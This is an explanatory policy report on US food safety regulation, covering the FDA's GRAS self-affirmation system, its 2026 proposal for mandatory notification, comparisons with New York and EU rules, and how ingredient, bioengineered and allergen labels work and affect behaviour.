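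The agency was also slow with ingredients it knew well. The scientific committee that reviewed GRAS substances in the 1970s and early 1980s had questioned 35 of the 422 it examined. By December 2009 the FDA had affirmed 17 of the 35 as GRAS. It had taken no final action on the other 18, and officials could not readily explain why. Members of the public and consumer groups had sent the FDA 11 petitions about GRAS substances between 2004 and 2008, and it had decided one of them.

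GAO made six recommendations and now lists four as implemented. The two still open are for the FDA to obtain basic information on every determination and to recheck old ones systematically. GAO closed the audit recommendation because the FDA published guidance in 2017 on how companies should document their conclusions. But GAO had asked for "random audits or some other means", and the FDA cannot tell from issuing guidance whether anyone has followed it.

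### The 2021 ruling

The Center for Food Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund, two advocacy groups, asked a federal court in New York to strike down the 2016 rule that made the voluntary system permanent. They argued that the FDA had unlawfully handed the companies it regulates its own duty to keep food safe, and that the rule conflicted with the food law. On 30 September 2021, Judge Broderick ruled against them on every claim.

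On the first claim, the judge reasoned that the FDA had not given away its power, since it could still disagree with a company and take enforcement action. On the second, the judge found that the statute could reasonably be read to allow voluntary notices and action after a violation, according to *Federal Court Sides with FDA and Upholds GRAS Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The judge applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a court reading the same statute today would owe the FDA less deference.

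Logan and Chan (2022) include *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* in a review of the year's important food and drug rulings because it changed nothing. Companies could still decide for themselves whether to notify the FDA. Jennifer Pomeranz, a public health researcher at New York University, told McDonagh that the court had found the FDA's practice lawful without finding that it kept food safe. But the court's reasoning relies heavily on enforcement after sale. If the FDA may let companies decide first because it can step in later, the system's safety depends on how soon the agency learns of unsafe ingredients.

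### Three ingredients that reached the market

**Caffeine in alcoholic drinks.** Caffeine can hide the feelings drinkers use to judge how drunk they are. Several companies sold canned drinks containing both caffeine and alcohol, and the FDA learned of the practice from media reports and other sources. The agency was reviewing the matter when GAO published its audit in February 2010. That November, the FDA sent warning letters that led four makers to stop distributing the drinks.

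The drinks had been on sale for several years, with the caffeine openly part of their appeal. But the FDA had no routine that would have led it to ask the makers for their safety reasoning before journalists took an interest.

Companies had used partially hydrogenated oils for decades, and by the early 2000s researchers had linked the trans fats in them to heart disease. In May 2004 the FDA received a petition to act on the oils. It set up a review team that year and replied in December that it had not reached a decision. Five years later it still had not decided, although it had required food companies to list trans fat on labels since 2006.

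The FDA announced in November 2013 that it no longer considered the oils GRAS. Neltner and Maffini, citing that notice, attributed eight deaths a day to the oils. The FDA confirmed its finding in 2015, eleven years after the petition, and gave companies three more years to remove them.

A compulsory notice would have made little difference here, because the FDA and the public both knew that the oils were in food. Companies had concluded that the oils were safe when the evidence looked more favorable, and neither they nor the FDA had to review that conclusion periodically as the evidence changed.

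**Tara flour.** The seeds of the tara tree, which grows in Peru, yield tara gum, a thickener with a well-established safety record, and tara flour, a protein-rich powder. In 2022 Daily Harvest, a meal delivery company, put the flour in a frozen lentil and leek product. Nobody had previously used it as a food ingredient in the United States, according to FDA's *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour* (2024).

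The product shipped in April, according to *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (Marler Blog, 2026), by a lawyer who represented many of the victims. The FDA heard on 17 June that customers were falling ill, and Daily Harvest recalled the product on 23 June. By October the agency had 393 reports of illness, including 133 people who had gone to hospital. Many had signs of liver damage. Marler writes that nearly forty people had their gallbladders removed.

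Daily Harvest investigated and named tara flour as the likely cause. Marler reports that the FDA asked for records of a GRAS conclusion and received none. The flour had passed from a mill in Peru to an importer in Colorado and a manufacturer in Minnesota before it reached Daily Harvest, and none of the four companies had produced a safety file.

In May 2024, the FDA published its finding that tara flour was not GRAS and was therefore an unapproved additive. Its toxicologists had searched two scientific databases and found 30 publications that looked relevant, but none supported the flour's safety as a food. They also learned of an unpublished rat study, but it was too short and its doses were too low to show that the flour was safe. Canada's food inspectors had already told businesses in September 2023 to avoid the flour.

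The FDA has not established that tara flour made people ill. Researchers have suggested two explanations, a natural amino acid in the flour that affected the livers of mice and contamination with the metal gadolinium, but neither has been proved. The agency based its finding on the lack of evidence that the flour is safe, and the law requires nothing more. A company that had tried to write a GRAS conclusion in early 2022 would have found the same lack of evidence.

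| | Caffeine in alcoholic drinks | Partially hydrogenated oils | Tara flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on sale before action | Several years | Decades | About two months, until the recall |
| Who noticed | Journalists and others | Researchers and petitioners | Customers who fell ill, then the seller |
| From alert to action | Less than a year from GAO's account of the review to the warning letters | 11 years from petition to final finding | 6 days to the recall, 22 months to the FDA's written finding |
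| The companies' safety conclusion | Not accepted by the FDA | Made long before, and out of date | None produced when the FDA asked |
| Type of harm | Immediate | Gradual | Immediate, cause still unproven |

In each case someone outside the FDA raised the alarm. People noticed the drinks and the lentils because the harm was quick, and the oils because scientists had studied trans fat for years. An obscure ingredient that slightly raised the risk of a common disease would be harder to notice, because its harm would be neither quick nor well studied. The three cases can't be used to estimate how often self-affirmed ingredients are unsafe, since they are only the ones that came to light, and most such ingredients may well be harmless. But they do show that the FDA's power to act after sale works best against harm that is easiest to see.

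### The loopholes

Companies can use, or the FDA has left open, the following gaps:

- Silent self-affirmation: a company declares an ingredient GRAS and tells nobody.
- Missing conclusion: a company sells an ingredient without making a safety determination, and no one checks.
- Withdrawal: a company stops the FDA's evaluation before a refusal and can keep selling.
- Sale despite doubts: a company can sell during the evaluation and even after an insufficient-basis letter.
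- Chosen judges: the seller employs or selects the people who decide that its ingredient is safe.
- Private reasoning: the law makes the key evidence public but lets the company keep its own analysis to itself.
- Uncounted intake: each company estimates how much people will eat without knowing what others are adding.
- Stale conclusion: neither the company nor the FDA has to recheck an old decision on a fixed schedule.
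- Supplement detour: a supplement maker declares a food use GRAS and so avoids notifying the FDA of a new ingredient.

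## The 2026 proposal to make notification compulsory

On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed a rule to close the first of these gaps, silent self-affirmation, by requiring companies to tell the agency when they declare an ingredient GRAS. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had directed the FDA in March 2025 to explore such a rule, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. The FDA is taking comments until 9 December, so the voluntary system remains in force for now.

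### Who would have to notify, and when

The duty would apply to "any person" who introduces a substance into interstate commerce on the basis of a GRAS conclusion. It would cover ingredients in human and animal food, and substances in packaging that touches food. The company would submit a notice online, and the FDA would have 45 days to decide whether the notice was complete enough to file. Once the FDA filed the notice, the company would have met its duty, whatever the agency later thought of the science.

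The FDA would then evaluate the notice and send one of the three replies it uses now. It would have 180 days, with two possible 90-day extensions instead of the one allowed now. A company might wait 405 days for an answer, but it could sell the ingredient in the meantime. It could also start selling before it submitted the notice, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). The FDA acknowledges that it has no power to require approval of GRAS substances before sale.

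A company would not need to send a full notice if:

- the FDA has already issued a no-questions letter for the same use;
- an FDA regulation lists or affirms the use as GRAS;
- the substance is a natural food that Americans widely ate before 1958, with only conventional processing and no known hazard;
- the FDA has considered it in another programme, such as the one for meat grown from animal cells, and saw no need for a notice;
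- the FDA has exempted the use because so little of the substance reaches the diet;
- the company already has an effective notification for a packaging substance, which protects only the manufacturer or supplier it names;
- the use is on a new public list of ingredients already on sale.

The proposal has no separate exception for FEMA's flavourings, which would need a notice or a place on the new list unless the FDA has formally reviewed them.

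The FDA has not specified which company in a supply chain must notify. Any of the four companies that handled tara flour could have assumed that another had filed. Arnold & Porter expects that suppliers will often be best placed to notify. A food manufacturer could rely on a supplier's listing or no-questions letter, but only if its ingredient and use were materially the same as those covered by the listing or letter.

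### A short form for ingredients already on sale

For existing ingredients, the FDA proposes a "streamlined submission" instead of a full notice. A company would give its name and address, name the substance, and list the foods it is used in, the amounts and the purposes. It would also submit evidence that the substance was on sale before the rule took effect, and the number of any notice it had withdrawn for the same use. It would not have to send safety data or explain why the use is GRAS. The FDA would post the submission on a public list without reviewing it, though the agency could later ask questions or demand a full notice or a food additive petition.

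The rule would take effect 60 days after the FDA published the final version. Companies could use the short form for one year after the effective date, and compulsory notification would begin 18 months after it. If the FDA published the final rule on 1 December 2028, for example, it would take effect on 30 January 2029. The maker of the plant-extract snack bar would have until 30 January 2030 to send the short form. If it missed that date, it would need to send a full notice by 30 July 2030, and the FDA estimates that preparing one would take 180 hours. These dates are plausible, since Petfood Industry's *FDA GRAS rule timeline pushed to December 2026* quotes a forecast that a final rule was unlikely before late 2028 or 2029, although the forecast assumed that the proposal would appear four months later than it did.

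Any ingredient on sale before the effective date would qualify for the short form, even one launched after the proposal was published, so companies have a reason to bring ingredients to market early. An insufficient-basis letter would bar a use from the short form, but a withdrawn notice would not, and withdrawals are far more common than such letters. A company that withdrew its notice because FDA scientists doubted its evidence could list the ingredient and go on selling it, although the agency could use the notice number to find its own file.

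The list would still help the FDA estimate how much of a substance people eat. If the snack company and the drinks company both declared their doses of the same extract, the agency could add them together for the first time. But it would not learn how much of each product people buy, and other companies using the extract in the same way could rely on the first listing without submitting anything.

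### If a company does not notify

The FDA would treat a missing notice as one factor in choosing which substances to review after sale, but it does not claim that the omission would by itself make a food unlawful. If the snack company sent no notice and the FDA discovered the extract anyway, the agency would still have to conclude that the use was not GRAS before it could act against the extract as an unapproved additive. The FDA can already do that today, but under the proposal the missing notice would give the extract higher priority for review.

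The proposal would do more to discourage withdrawals. A company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer satisfy the duty to notify, but one that waited for a refusal would, so more of the FDA's objections might become public. A company that fears losing customers over a published refusal may still prefer to withdraw, since the only stated penalty is a higher chance of review.

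### The FDA's reasons and the cost

The FDA bases its case on "informational asymmetry", the economists' term for one side of a transaction knowing more than the other. Shoppers assume that the substances in their food are safe and cannot tell when a company has wrongly declared one GRAS. The FDA also lacks information. It argues that with compulsory notices it could check that each conclusion had a scientific basis and might find problems before anyone fell ill.

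The FDA would learn more from the rule than shoppers would. The agency suggests that consumers would spend less effort searching for information about ingredients, but it has no data on how many of them search for it.

In its economic analysis, the FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5 million a year at a 3% discount rate, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million. An affected small business would pay between $7,800 and $53,100.

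Most of the estimated cost is paperwork, such as reading the rule, revising procedures, and preparing and reviewing submissions. The FDA could not estimate what companies would spend on new safety studies, and it left out the cost of extra enforcement. Those missing costs would arise mainly where the rule did the most good, because a company with sound safety evidence would only have to write it up and submit it, while a company without it might have to pay for studies or take its product off the market.

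The FDA put no figure on the benefits because it lacks data on the illnesses and deaths caused by ingredients wrongly declared safe. It has asked the public for such data. US agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million. The rule would therefore roughly cover its estimated cost if it prevented one death a year, but nobody knows whether it would.

### The objection that the rule is too weak

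Consumer Reports (2026), in *FDA: Close the Secret Food Additive Loophole*, objects that the proposal would let companies register existing ingredients without safety data and sell new ones without review. It also objects that companies could ignore the rule and stay on the market, and could keep safety data from the public by calling the data confidential. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, called the proposal an important step forward but said the FDA still would not have the full picture of the chemicals already in food (CSPI, 2026).

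Robert Moskow, an investment analyst at TD Cowen, saw the proposed rule as good news for food companies. Just Food quoted him calling it "relatively accommodative" because it would require neither approval before sale nor a review of existing self-affirmed ingredients.

The FDA says the list would help it decide which existing ingredients to examine first. According to the *Fact Sheet* from HHS, the FDA's parent department, the agency has also set up its first systematic process for assessing substances already on the market. The FDA's economists considered requiring full notices for all existing ingredients, but the agency proposed the short form. That would give it a list quickly, but it would know little about an ingredient's safety until it chose to examine that ingredient. The FDA was slow to follow up on substances its scientific committee had questioned, which suggests that many ingredients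 would wait a long time to be examined.

The complaint about confidentiality applies less to full notices, because a GRAS conclusion cannot legally depend on secret data. It hardly applies to the short form, which requires no safety data.

### The dispute over the FDA's powers

In 2016 the FDA agreed that "we lack express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices", but added that it might still have the power to do so. It now relies on section 701(a) of the food law, which lets it issue rules for the law's "efficient enforcement". It argues that the law bans unapproved additives, and that it cannot enforce the ban efficiently against ingredients it does not know about.

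Federal appeals courts accepted binding rules under that section in 1977 and 1981. In *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule* (2026), Harrison and Smith, lawyers who advise food companies, think those cases are a poor guide to the GRAS proposal. They say the earlier rules filled in standards that Congress had written into the law, such as good manufacturing practice, whereas GRAS is an exemption that applies automatically when the scientific facts support it. Congress also wrote compulsory notices into the law for packaging substances and new supplement ingredients, but not for GRAS.

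The 2021 court ruling held that the law did not oblige the FDA to demand notices, and left open whether the law allows it to. But the judge's doubts about an indirect duty help the industry's side, as does the end of the *Chevron* doctrine. Harrison and Smith call the question "genuinely open", which seems fair.

Congress could resolve it, and Kennedy has asked for more authority. Senator Roger Marshall introduced a bill in November 2025 that would add compulsory notification, a public list and reviews after sale to the statute, according to Petfood Industry.

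### Whether the rule would work

Even a lawful rule could miss the companies with the weakest evidence. Harrison and Smith argue that these companies would have every reason not to notify, while those with strong evidence would comply. The FDA could not hold a failure to notify against them until it had found the ingredient some other way. It also did little about some ingredients it already knew were a problem. It issued only warning letters over delta-8 THC, an intoxicating compound related to the one in cannabis. It issued an import alert for the herb ashwagandha but took no enforcement action within the United States.

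This argument leaves out food manufacturers, some of which already look for a no-questions letter before they buy an ingredient. Today they can infer little from an ingredient's absence from the FDA's inventory, because many law-abiding companies never send a notice. If notices were compulsory, an absence would be a warning sign. That would not help when the company that makes the ingredient also puts it in the food, or when the buyer never checks the inventory.

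The FDA may also struggle with the volume. It expects 2,418 short submissions for human food and 155 for animal food, almost twice the number of notices it filed between 1998 and March 2025. It also expects 98 more firms to send full notices each year, while recently it received about 75 notices a year in total. Harrison and Smith cite the notifications that supplement makers must send about claims such as "calcium builds strong bones". The FDA could not keep up, so it now keeps them on file and rarely reviews them. Consumer Reports prefers a safety review before sale, which would need far more staff than the proposed rule.

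Harrison and Smith suggest a basic registry for all ingredients. Full notices would remain voluntary and earn some legal protection. Their registry would resemble what the GAO recommended in 2010. The FDA has analysed a version of this idea in which new ingredients could also use the short form.

### Stricter models in New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made companies disclose their safety evidence, and the European Union requires approval before sale.

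| | FDA proposal | New York act | EU rules on additives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges safety | The company | The company | The European Food Safety Authority |
| Must the company wait for approval? | No | No | Yes |
| Ingredients already on sale | Name, uses and proof of earlier sale | A report with the safety evidence | A fresh evaluation of every additive approved before 2009 |
| Status in December 2026 | Open for comment | Vetoed | In force |

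New York's Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act covered self-affirmed ingredients in food sold in the state. Venable's *New York's Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026) explains that companies would have had to report how they made an ingredient, why they considered it safe and how much of it people would eat. The state would have published the reports in a searchable database, with protection for trade secrets and some exemptions for small businesses. The act would also have banned Red Dye 3, potassium bromate and propylparaben.

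The Assembly passed the act by 106 votes to 32 and the Senate passed it unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026). Hochul wrote that overseeing ingredients was "traditionally and more appropriately the role of the federal government". She also objected that the act would cost the state millions of dollars just as the federal government was starting to act.

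CSPI (2025), which supported the act, estimated that the database would cost $250,000 to set up and that fees would repay this. Opponents quoted in *From the News*, a page run by the Consumer Brands Association, a trade group, said the act would cost the state $21 million over three years. CSPI's figure covers only the database, so it leaves out much of the work that worried Hochul.

The governor's federal argument is weaker, because the FDA's proposal would not collect the safety evidence for existing ingredients that the New York act was meant to reveal. CSPI had cited the proposal in August as a reason to sign the act. A public database in New York would also have served readers in every other state. Anna Kelles, who sponsored the act in the Assembly, plans to reintroduce it, according to *Hochul vetoes food additives bill, and Kelles vows to bring it back* (2026).

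In the European Union, companies cannot declare their own additives safe. Under Regulation 1333/2008, they may use only additives on an official list, in the foods and amounts that the list allows. To add a substance to the list, a company applies to the European Commission, which asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a scientific opinion. EFSA has nine months to give it, and the Commission has another nine to propose a decision to the member states. Requests for more data can extend the process. The company must also show a technological need for the additive and must not use it to mislead consumers.

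The applicant still supplies most of the evidence. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to leave out a study with unfavorable results.

EU law also addresses outdated safety conclusions by requiring EFSA to re-evaluate more than 300 additives that the EU had approved before 20 January 2009. EFSA missed the final deadline of 2020, but the programme has changed what companies may sell. Titanium dioxide, a white colouring, had been used in sweets and chewing gum for decades when EFSA concluded in 2021 that it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it as a food additive the following year.

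Approval before sale has limits too, because whether a substance needs approval depends on how the law classifies it. Tara flour would probably have needed approval in the EU under a separate law on novel foods, which covers foods that Europeans did not eat to a significant degree before May 1997. Partially hydrogenated oils counted as ordinary food, so neither law required approval for them. The EU's limit on industrial trans fat became binding on all food in April 2021, almost three years after the main US deadline for removing the oils.

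## What an ingredient label reveals and leaves out

A company must normally list an ingredient on the package, whether the FDA approved it or the company declared it GRAS. The FDA's *A Food Labeling Guide* gives a simple example, "Pinto Beans, Water, and Salt", in which the beans weigh most and the salt least. Most lists are harder to read, partly because the rules let companies group, shorten or omit some names.

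### How companies build the list

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to list ingredients but largely exempted foods for which the FDA had set a standard recipe, such as mayonnaise. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 ended that exemption. It also required companies to name synthetic dyes and to put a Nutrition Facts panel on most packaged foods.

The main rule today, *Food; designation of ingredients* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires each ingredient to appear under its common name. Ingredients that make up 2% or less of the food don't have to be listed in order of weight and can go at the end, after a phrase such as "contains 2 percent or less of". If an ingredient has several components, as chocolate chips do, the company can list them in parentheses after its name or merge them into the main list. If they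 are merged, a shopper can't tell whether a cookie's sugar came from the chocolate, the dough or both.

A list can also include ingredients that are not in the food. A cracker maker that switches between oils as prices change may write "contains one or more of the following" and name cottonseed, palm and soybean oil. Labeling rules forbid this when fat is the main ingredient.

Companies don't have to state percentages, and without them the order of ingredients can mislead. Suppose 100 grams of a cereal bar contain 30 grams of oats, 14 of sugar, 12 of corn syrup and 9 of honey. In ingredient lists, "sugar" means only sucrose from cane or beet, so corn syrup and honey appear separately. Oats come first, although the three sweeteners together weigh 35 grams. The Nutrition Facts panel helps by giving the grams of added sugars, but it doesn't show how much fruit is in a fruit bar.

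### Collective names and leftovers

The 1938 law itself allows collective names such as "spices" and "flavorings". Another FDA rule, *Foods; labeling of spices, flavorings, colorings and chemical preservatives*, gives the details. Some substances must still appear by name, including salt, monosodium glutamate, and onion and garlic powder.

The FDA's rule uses strawberry shortcake as an example. Suppose a bakery sells a packaged shortcake with no strawberries and buys its strawberry flavour from a supplier that has mixed forty aroma chemicals in a solvent. On the drum's label, the supplier can replace the names of any chemicals that FDA regulations authorise with one sentence stating that they are all approved. It must name the others, such as flavourings that rely only on the conclusions of FEMA's expert panel. The bakery may therefore learn some of the names, but on the shortcake's label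 it can write "artificial flavor" for the whole blend.

| What goes into the shortcake | What the bakery must put on the list |
|---|---|
| Wheat flour, sugar, salt | Each by name |
| Forty aroma chemicals | "artificial flavor" |
| The solvent that carried them | Nothing, if too little remains to matter in the cake |
| The dye Red 40 | "Red 40" |
| Annatto, a colouring from seeds | "color added" is enough |
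| Potassium sorbate | Its name and its function, such as "preservative" |

The front of the box must also describe the strawberry flavour as artificial, but the shopper does not learn what produces it. If the supplier had extracted all forty chemicals from plants, the ingredient list could read "natural flavor", although the solvent and additives in the blend would not need to be natural, as Allen notes in the trade publication *Food Safety Tech*.

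The solvent can be left off the list if it counts as an "incidental additive", a substance left over from processing or from another ingredient that is present at an insignificant level and has no effect in the finished food. For sulphites, preservatives that can trigger asthma attacks, the FDA defines insignificant as less than 10 parts per million. For most other substances, the company decides what counts as insignificant.

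The flavour rule also limits what the government can see. A supplier that sells a flavour as free of artificial ingredients must certify this in writing, and a false certificate can lead to prosecution. FDA inspectors who check the certificate may see which substances are in the blend but not how much of each. They can't make the formula public except in a court case.

Suppliers have a reasonable case for secrecy, because a competitor could use a full list to copy a flavour and forty chemical names would mean little to most shoppers. But a shopper who does care can't tell from the label which products contain a particular chemical. In 2018 the FDA banned several artificial flavourings that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Regulatory Review's *Sugar, Spice, Are Additives Nice?* points out that labels had listed some of them only as "artificial flavors". The FDA said the small amounts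 in food posed no risk to people, and that it was acting because the law bars any additive that causes cancer in animals. Shoppers who were less confident would have had to give up artificial flavours altogether to avoid those chemicals.

Collective names may soon matter to regulators as well. On 2 December 2026 the Trump administration published a draft research definition of ultraprocessed food that relies on ingredient lists, according to *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026). Any product with a certified colour or a non-nutritive sweetener automatically counts as ultraprocessed, and companies must name both. Ingredients that modify flavour or texture may also count, with some exemptions. If an exemption depended on which flavouring a product contained, the words "artificial flavor" would not be enough to tell whether it applied.

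### Who checks the label

The FDA allows for some error in the nutrition values that companies declare, since crops and laboratory methods vary. A food can contain up to 20% more calories, fat, sugar or sodium than its label states. The frozen lasagna in the FDA's guide lists 850 milligrams of sodium a cup, 37% of the recommended daily limit, but could contain 1,020 milligrams, or 44%, and still comply. A food must contain at least 80% of the stated amount of a vitamin that occurs in it naturally, and at least 100% if the company adds the vitamin.

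In 1994 the FDA checked the accuracy of the new nutrition panels on what GAO describes as a statistically selected sample of 300 product labels, and it repeated the check two years later. According to HHS's *Nutrition Facts Labels Getting It Right* (1996), the labels were correct in 87% of tests the first time and 91% the second. The health secretary, Donna Shalala, said consumers' confidence in the label was "well placed".

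Shen and colleagues report a much worse figure for 1994, when 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both figures can be right, because HHS counted individual tests and Shen and colleagues counted products. If a laboratory checks ten values on every label and 87% of the values are correct, with errors falling at random, about three-quarters of the labels will have at least one error. The real share was probably lower, since errors clustered in certain nutrients. Even in 1996, only 54% of vitamin A values were accurate, which HHS attributed partly to the difficulty of measuring the vitamin. Labels were more reliable for calories than for vitamins.

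These figures are now thirty years old. Meat+Poultry's *Mind the gaps* quotes a GAO official who called the FDA's accuracy research "limited and outdated" and said the agency had not randomly sampled labels since 1996. According to Shen and colleagues, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees meat and poultry labels, also stopped random sampling. Checks then consisted mostly of inspectors reading labels. Inspectors can see that a sodium line is missing, but GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) had already warned that such reviews cannot verify nutrient values.

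GAO had also asked the FDA and USDA to plan a joint assessment of all food labels. USDA commissioned its own test of 300 products in 1996 using the FDA's method, but the agencies had no plan to coordinate their work. GAO nevertheless lists the recommendation as implemented.

Shen and colleagues blame weak enforcement partly on divided responsibility. The FDA and USDA review labels differently and define some claims differently, while the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising. Hundreds of thousands of claims are on the market. Shen and colleagues count two injunctions in a decade, but this understates enforcement because the FDA also corrects labels by contacting manufacturers. HHS said the FDA would do this with the inaccurate labels it found in 1996.

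Consumers cannot sue under federal food law. Some sue under state law, but Shen and colleagues judge that these expensive cases have done little to make claims more reliable. Competitors can sue under a federal law against false advertising. Shen and colleagues give the example of POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company that sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "Pomegranate Blueberry" that was 99.4% apple and grape juice and 0.3% pomegranate juice. Shen and colleagues call the suit successful, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 only that POM could sue, and a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later.

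The random checks of the 1990s tested nutrition values, not whether ingredient lists were complete. A laboratory could find an undeclared preservative but would have much more trouble showing that a "natural flavor" label was false, because the term covers so many substances.

### The bioengineered label

In 2016 Congress required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients and barred states from setting their own labelling rules. USDA wrote the federal rules in 2018, and they became compulsory in January 2022. Grocers and campaign groups sued, arguing that the rules let companies avoid clear disclosure. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts this history in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025).

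Congress let manufacturers disclose genetic modification through text, a symbol or an electronic link, such as a QR code. The wording beside the code is "Scan here for more food information", with a telephone number, and it does not mention genetic modification. Shoppers who want to avoid modified ingredients have to guess that the code is relevant, then scan it on each product.

Congress had foreseen that QR codes might not work and ordered a study. After reading it, USDA concluded that shoppers would not have sufficient access to the information. The law then required the department to provide "additional and comparable options". USDA added a text-message service but let manufacturers choose between it and the unchanged QR code, so a company could still use the code alone. In 2022 a district court held both options unlawful but left them in force to avoid disrupting the food industry. In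 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ordered an end to them, with time for companies to adjust.

The second dispute was over highly refined ingredients. The law covers food that "contains" modified genetic material, and refining soybeans into oil or sugar beet into sugar removes most of that material. USDA decided that a food did not contain the material if tests could not detect it. A company could validate its refining process once and then skip further testing as long as the process stayed the same, even if scientists later developed a more sensitive test. The Ninth Circuit rejected USDA's reasoning because a substance can be present even if a particular test does not detect it.

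There is a reasonable case for exempting these foods. Sugar from modified beets is chemically the same as other sugar, so a label would give shoppers information about farming rather than about the contents of the packet. Some shoppers want that information, though. Natural Grocers, a chain of 162 stores that tries not to sell genetically engineered products, told the court that it had to identify such foods at its own expense.

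The court held that USDA could exempt foods containing less than a set amount of modified material, provided it used the power Congress gave it for that purpose, so the ruling did not require labels on all refined foods. The judges also let USDA require the word "bioengineered", although the department admitted that "GMO" was more familiar.

A federal court has since given USDA until 1 January 2028 to rewrite the rules (Inklebarger, 2026, *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*). The 80% forecast may prove too high if USDA sets a minimum amount that exempts most refined ingredients. The law firm Keller and Heckman expects USDA to change how it treats those ingredients and warns that companies using QR codes may have to switch to printed text or symbols. By then, companies will have been able to rely on QR codes for six years after the rules became compulsory, although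 USDA had found the codes inadequate before it issued the rules.

Enforcement is also limited. The law prohibits companies from knowingly failing to disclose and lets USDA audit their records, but it bars the department from recalling a food over a missing disclosure.

### Why the allergen rule is harder to avoid

The Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act applies to foods labelled since 1 January 2006, according to FEMA's guidance to flavour companies. It originally covered eight allergens: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat and soybeans. Congress later added sesame, effective in 2023. The company must print the allergen's plain name on the package, either in the ingredient list, as in "whey (milk)", or in a "Contains" statement beside it. A QR code cannot replace the printed name. For fish, shellfish and tree nuts, the company must name the specific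 kind, such as cod or almonds.

The law overrides the exceptions for flavours, colours and incidental additives when they contain a major allergen. If the shortcake's flavour blend included a milk protein, the bakery would have to declare milk, however little remained in the cake. Before 2023, a company could list sesame only as "spices" or "natural flavor".

The allergen law exempts highly refined oils, much as the bioengineered rule exempts some refined ingredients. But refining removes nearly all the protein that causes reactions, so the exemption fits the law's purpose. A company that wants to exempt another ingredient has to send evidence to the FDA instead of deciding for itself.

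Mistakes in allergen labeling are also easier to detect and correct. Laboratories can test for most of the listed allergens, and people often react within minutes or hours, so an undeclared allergen is soon noticed. The FDA can order a recall if the allergen is likely to cause serious harm and the company won't act.

The rule does not cover traces that get into a food by accident from shared equipment, and warnings such as "may contain peanuts" are voluntary. The rule also protects only people whose allergen is on the list. The European Union requires companies to declare mustard, but the United States does not. The FDA's definition of a spice includes mustard flour, so an American with a mustard allergy may find only the word "spices" on the package.

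## Who changed behaviour when food labels changed

A food label can change what people eat in four ways. Shoppers may read it and choose differently. Producers may change a recipe, for example to avoid having to declare an ingredient. Retailers may refuse to stock a product because of its label, and regulators or litigants may act on the information. Recipe changes can reach the most people, because they also affect shoppers who never read labels. Researchers have mostly studied shoppers and producers, since purchases and recipes are easier to measure.

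### The average effect in 60 studies

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 60 studies from 11 countries. On average, labels led people to consume 6.6% fewer calories, 10.6% less total fat and 13.5% more vegetables. For an 800-calorie dinner, the calorie reduction would be about 53 calories, or half a banana.

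Producers cut artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%. The trans fat figure is an average of only three results, with a plausible range of 37.5% to 91.1%. The percentages for shoppers and producers are also hard to compare, because a company can remove nearly all the trans fat from a cracker and still sell it, but it can't remove nearly all the calories.

The 60 studies examined real or experimental changes in labelling, but their designs differed and they covered both voluntary and compulsory labels. A study that compares purchases before and after a new label also includes the effects of any news coverage, price changes and other laws from the same period. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant differences between types of label, countries or study designs, but they had only three to five results for some outcomes and could easily have missed real differences.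 They searched for studies in 2014, too early to include Chile's warning labels.

### Trans fat in the United States

In 2003 the FDA announced that companies would have to state the grams of trans fat on the Nutrition Facts panel, and the rule took effect in 2006. Between 2007 and 2011, companies reduced the trans fat in 66% of processed foods, according to a market analysis cited in *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study for England. The average content fell by 49%, including a 30% drop in the first year. These figures leave out any recipes that companies changed between 2003 and 2006 to prepare for the rule, so the full response was probably larger.

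Blood tests show a similar decline. Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, used blood samples from a national health survey of children and teenagers. Their trans fat levels fell by an average of 61.9% over the decade. Unlike the figures on packages, blood samples do not depend on accurate labelling by companies.

The label was not the only cause, because some cities and states restricted trans fat in the same period. *Trans Fatty Acid Intakes and Food Sources in the U.S. Population* reports that in 2009 one state enacted a limit and 13 others were considering one. Restrepo also found that elaidic acid, which is common in partially hydrogenated oils, fell by 67.2%, while vaccenic acid, which occurs naturally in beef and milk, fell by 60.5%. The oils contain some vaccenic acid too, but such similar declines suggest that something else,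 perhaps a change in diet, explains part of the fall.

Canada introduced trans fat labelling in 2003. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* includes a study by Friesen and Innis that measured trans fat in breast milk. Trans fat made up 7.1% of the fatty acids in 1998. It averaged 6.2%, 5.3% and then 4.6% in three successive five-month periods from November 2004 to January 2006. The later samples came from different women, and the study has no figure for 2003, so the decline may have begun before the label.

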